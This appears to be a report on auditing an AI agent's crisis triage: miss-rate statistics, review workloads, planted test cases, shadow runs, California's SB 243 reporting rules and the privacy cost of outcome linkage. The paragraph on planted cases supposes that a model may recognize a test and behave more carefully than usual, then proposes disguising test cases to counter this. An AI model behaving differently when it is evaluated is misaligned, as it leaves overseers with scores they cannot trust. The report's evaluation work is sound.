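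A protocol written with a clinician reduced such attributions to under 1% of replies. It also made the models engage less with identity in general, which may be a loss for a user whose problem does involve their identity.

The equal recognition rates come from clear cases and may not hold for ambiguous ones. The researchers kept only suicide posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or behavior, and Guey and colleagues also found almost no bias in clear cases. On posts from the same forum that described distress without mentioning suicide, the models attributed the distress to a marginalized identity three times as often as on the suicide posts. A developer should therefore run paired tests on ambiguous messages in every language the agent supports.

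### How many conversations to read

Suppose reviewers examine n true emergencies and find that the agent missed none. If its real miss rate were m, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of m with 95% confidence, that chance must be below 5%, which works out to

n ≥ 3/m, approximately

Reviewers therefore need 300 emergencies without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%. If they find one miss, they need about 475 emergencies to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630.

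Most of the work lies in finding the emergencies. This table shows how many randomly chosen cases contain 300 of them on average:

| | Base rate | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance calls in the Quebec region | 20.3% | 1,500 |
| Calls to 988, counting those where it sent help | 2.0% | 15,000 |
| Chatbot conversations, using OpenAI's estimate | 0.15% | 200,000 |

Reviewing 200,000 conversations at Nashville's rate of 11.5 minutes each would take about 38,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 18 people. The developer would need to repeat that work for each group of users whose miss rate it wants to bound separately, such as people writing in Spanish.

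A looser bound requires far less data. Showing that the miss rate is below 10%, roughly what dispatch centers achieve, takes only 30 emergencies, or 20,000 conversations. But a good agent could easily fail this test. An agent with a true miss rate of 5% has only about a one-in-five chance of getting through 30 emergencies without a miss.

### Finding misses faster

A developer can read fewer conversations by choosing those more likely to contain an emergency. Dispatch centers already do this. The Monterey County EMS Agency, for example, requires review of every choking, CPR and childbirth call.

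An agent's misses are among the conversations it did not flag. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, an agent with 99% specificity missed 15 of the 150 people in danger, or about one in every 6,600 of the nearly 99,000 unflagged users. If a second, more sensitive classifier picked out 2% of the unflagged conversations and caught 12 of the 15, reviewers reading that 2% would find one miss in about every 165 conversations.

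The weakness is that neither system detected the other three people. Reviewers can look for them by also reading a random 2,000 of the remaining 97,000 conversations, but each conversation in that sample represents about 48. Finding a single miss would therefore add about 48 to the estimated total, and finding none would not rule out the three.

A developer can avoid the search by planting test cases, for example by writing 300 conversations in which the user is in danger and counting how many the agent catches. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models this way in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*. They asked the models to sort messages into six kinds of crisis and to rate suicide risk on a five-level scale. No model did well across the whole benchmark, which also covers areas such as privacy and ethics.

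A perfect score on planted cases bounds the miss rate only for similar cases. Simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than real ones. Xiong and colleagues also took some test material from datasets published years ago, which the models may have seen in training.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. A developer can make test cases harder to recognize by placing them in accounts with weeks of ordinary history. The developer can then mix them with anonymized real conversations and ask people or another model to pick out the fakes. If they can do so reliably, the agent probably can too, and a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves with real users.

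Running the agent silently alongside people avoids both problems. At a crisis line, for example, the agent could read each conversation as it happens and record the level it would choose, while the counselor handles it. The callers are real, and emergencies are more common among them than among chatbot users.

But as with the transcripts from Lebanon's helpline, the agent benefits from questions a person asked. Silent running cannot show whether the agent would have asked them or whether a user would have answered a machine. The counselor's judgment is also an imperfect standard. In addition, people who contact a crisis line have already decided to seek help.

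Each method has a different weakness, so a developer learns most by comparing their results. If an agent catches 99% of planted emergencies but only 80% of the emergencies that counselors identify, the planted cases are probably too easy.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), operators must refer users who express either to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and publish details of the protocol on their websites. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services.

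From July 1, 2027, California operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* lists what the reports must contain:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
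- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user

The office will publish data from the reports. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not specify which methods are suitable, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a person injured by an operator's failure to comply can sue.

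The number of referrals is a very poor measure of triage. Two operators could each report 1,134 referrals even if one reached 135 people in danger and the other reached 20. An operator could also raise its number by giving every sad user a hotline, or lower it by missing more people in danger.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular audits by an independent third party, and counts of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Neither count would have revealed the miss rate, but an auditor could have estimated it by sampling conversations. The final law does not require operators to report such an estimate.

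### Who could learn what happened next

Even a careful reading of the conversation cannot show what happened after the user closed the window. Several people or organizations could find out, each at some cost to privacy:

| Who | What they could learn | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by asking later | Whether the user says they are safe | The question may appear on a screen that someone else can see |
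| A trusted contact | Whether they reached the user, and how the user was | The company learns about the user's life from another person |
| A crisis line that took over | What the counselor decided, and whether help arrived | Two organizations combine their records of one crisis |
| A health agency or researcher | Whether the user went to a hospital or died | Someone has to connect a private conversation to a real name |

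An audit can follow users who stop replying only if it links their conversations to outside records. Denmark can do this for emergency calls because every resident has a civil registration number that links the call to hospital and death records. Even there, only 61% of the calls in the audit by Andersen and colleagues had both a valid number and a dispatch code.

In the United States, the IAED is only now trying something similar on a large scale. Barrus and Murray report that it announced a partnership with ESO Solutions in November 2025 to link dispatch records to ambulance and hospital outcomes. The IAED's database holds over 31 million calls.

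A chatbot company would have a harder time linking users to their outcomes, since many never give their full name. The outcomes are also rare. The Danish audit found one potentially preventable death for every 5,249 callers ranked below the top level, and the rate among ordinary chatbot users is presumably far lower. A useful study would have to link records for a very large number of people, most of whom were never in danger.

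An independent research body could limit the exposure of private data. The company would send it names, dates of birth and triage levels, but no conversations, so the health agency would not learn what anyone had written. The body would match this data with death records and return only totals, such as how many users rated "elevated" died within 30 days, so the company would not learn who had died.

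This would still create a list of named people the agent had flagged as at risk, and a leak or a court order could expose it. Asking for consent first would be fairer to users, but those hiding a plan are probably the least likely to agree. The totals would then leave out some of the people the agent is most likely to miss.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's reports contain no personal information about users. This protects people who confided in a chatbot, but it also prevents the Office of Suicide Prevention from using the reports to check whether any of them later died.
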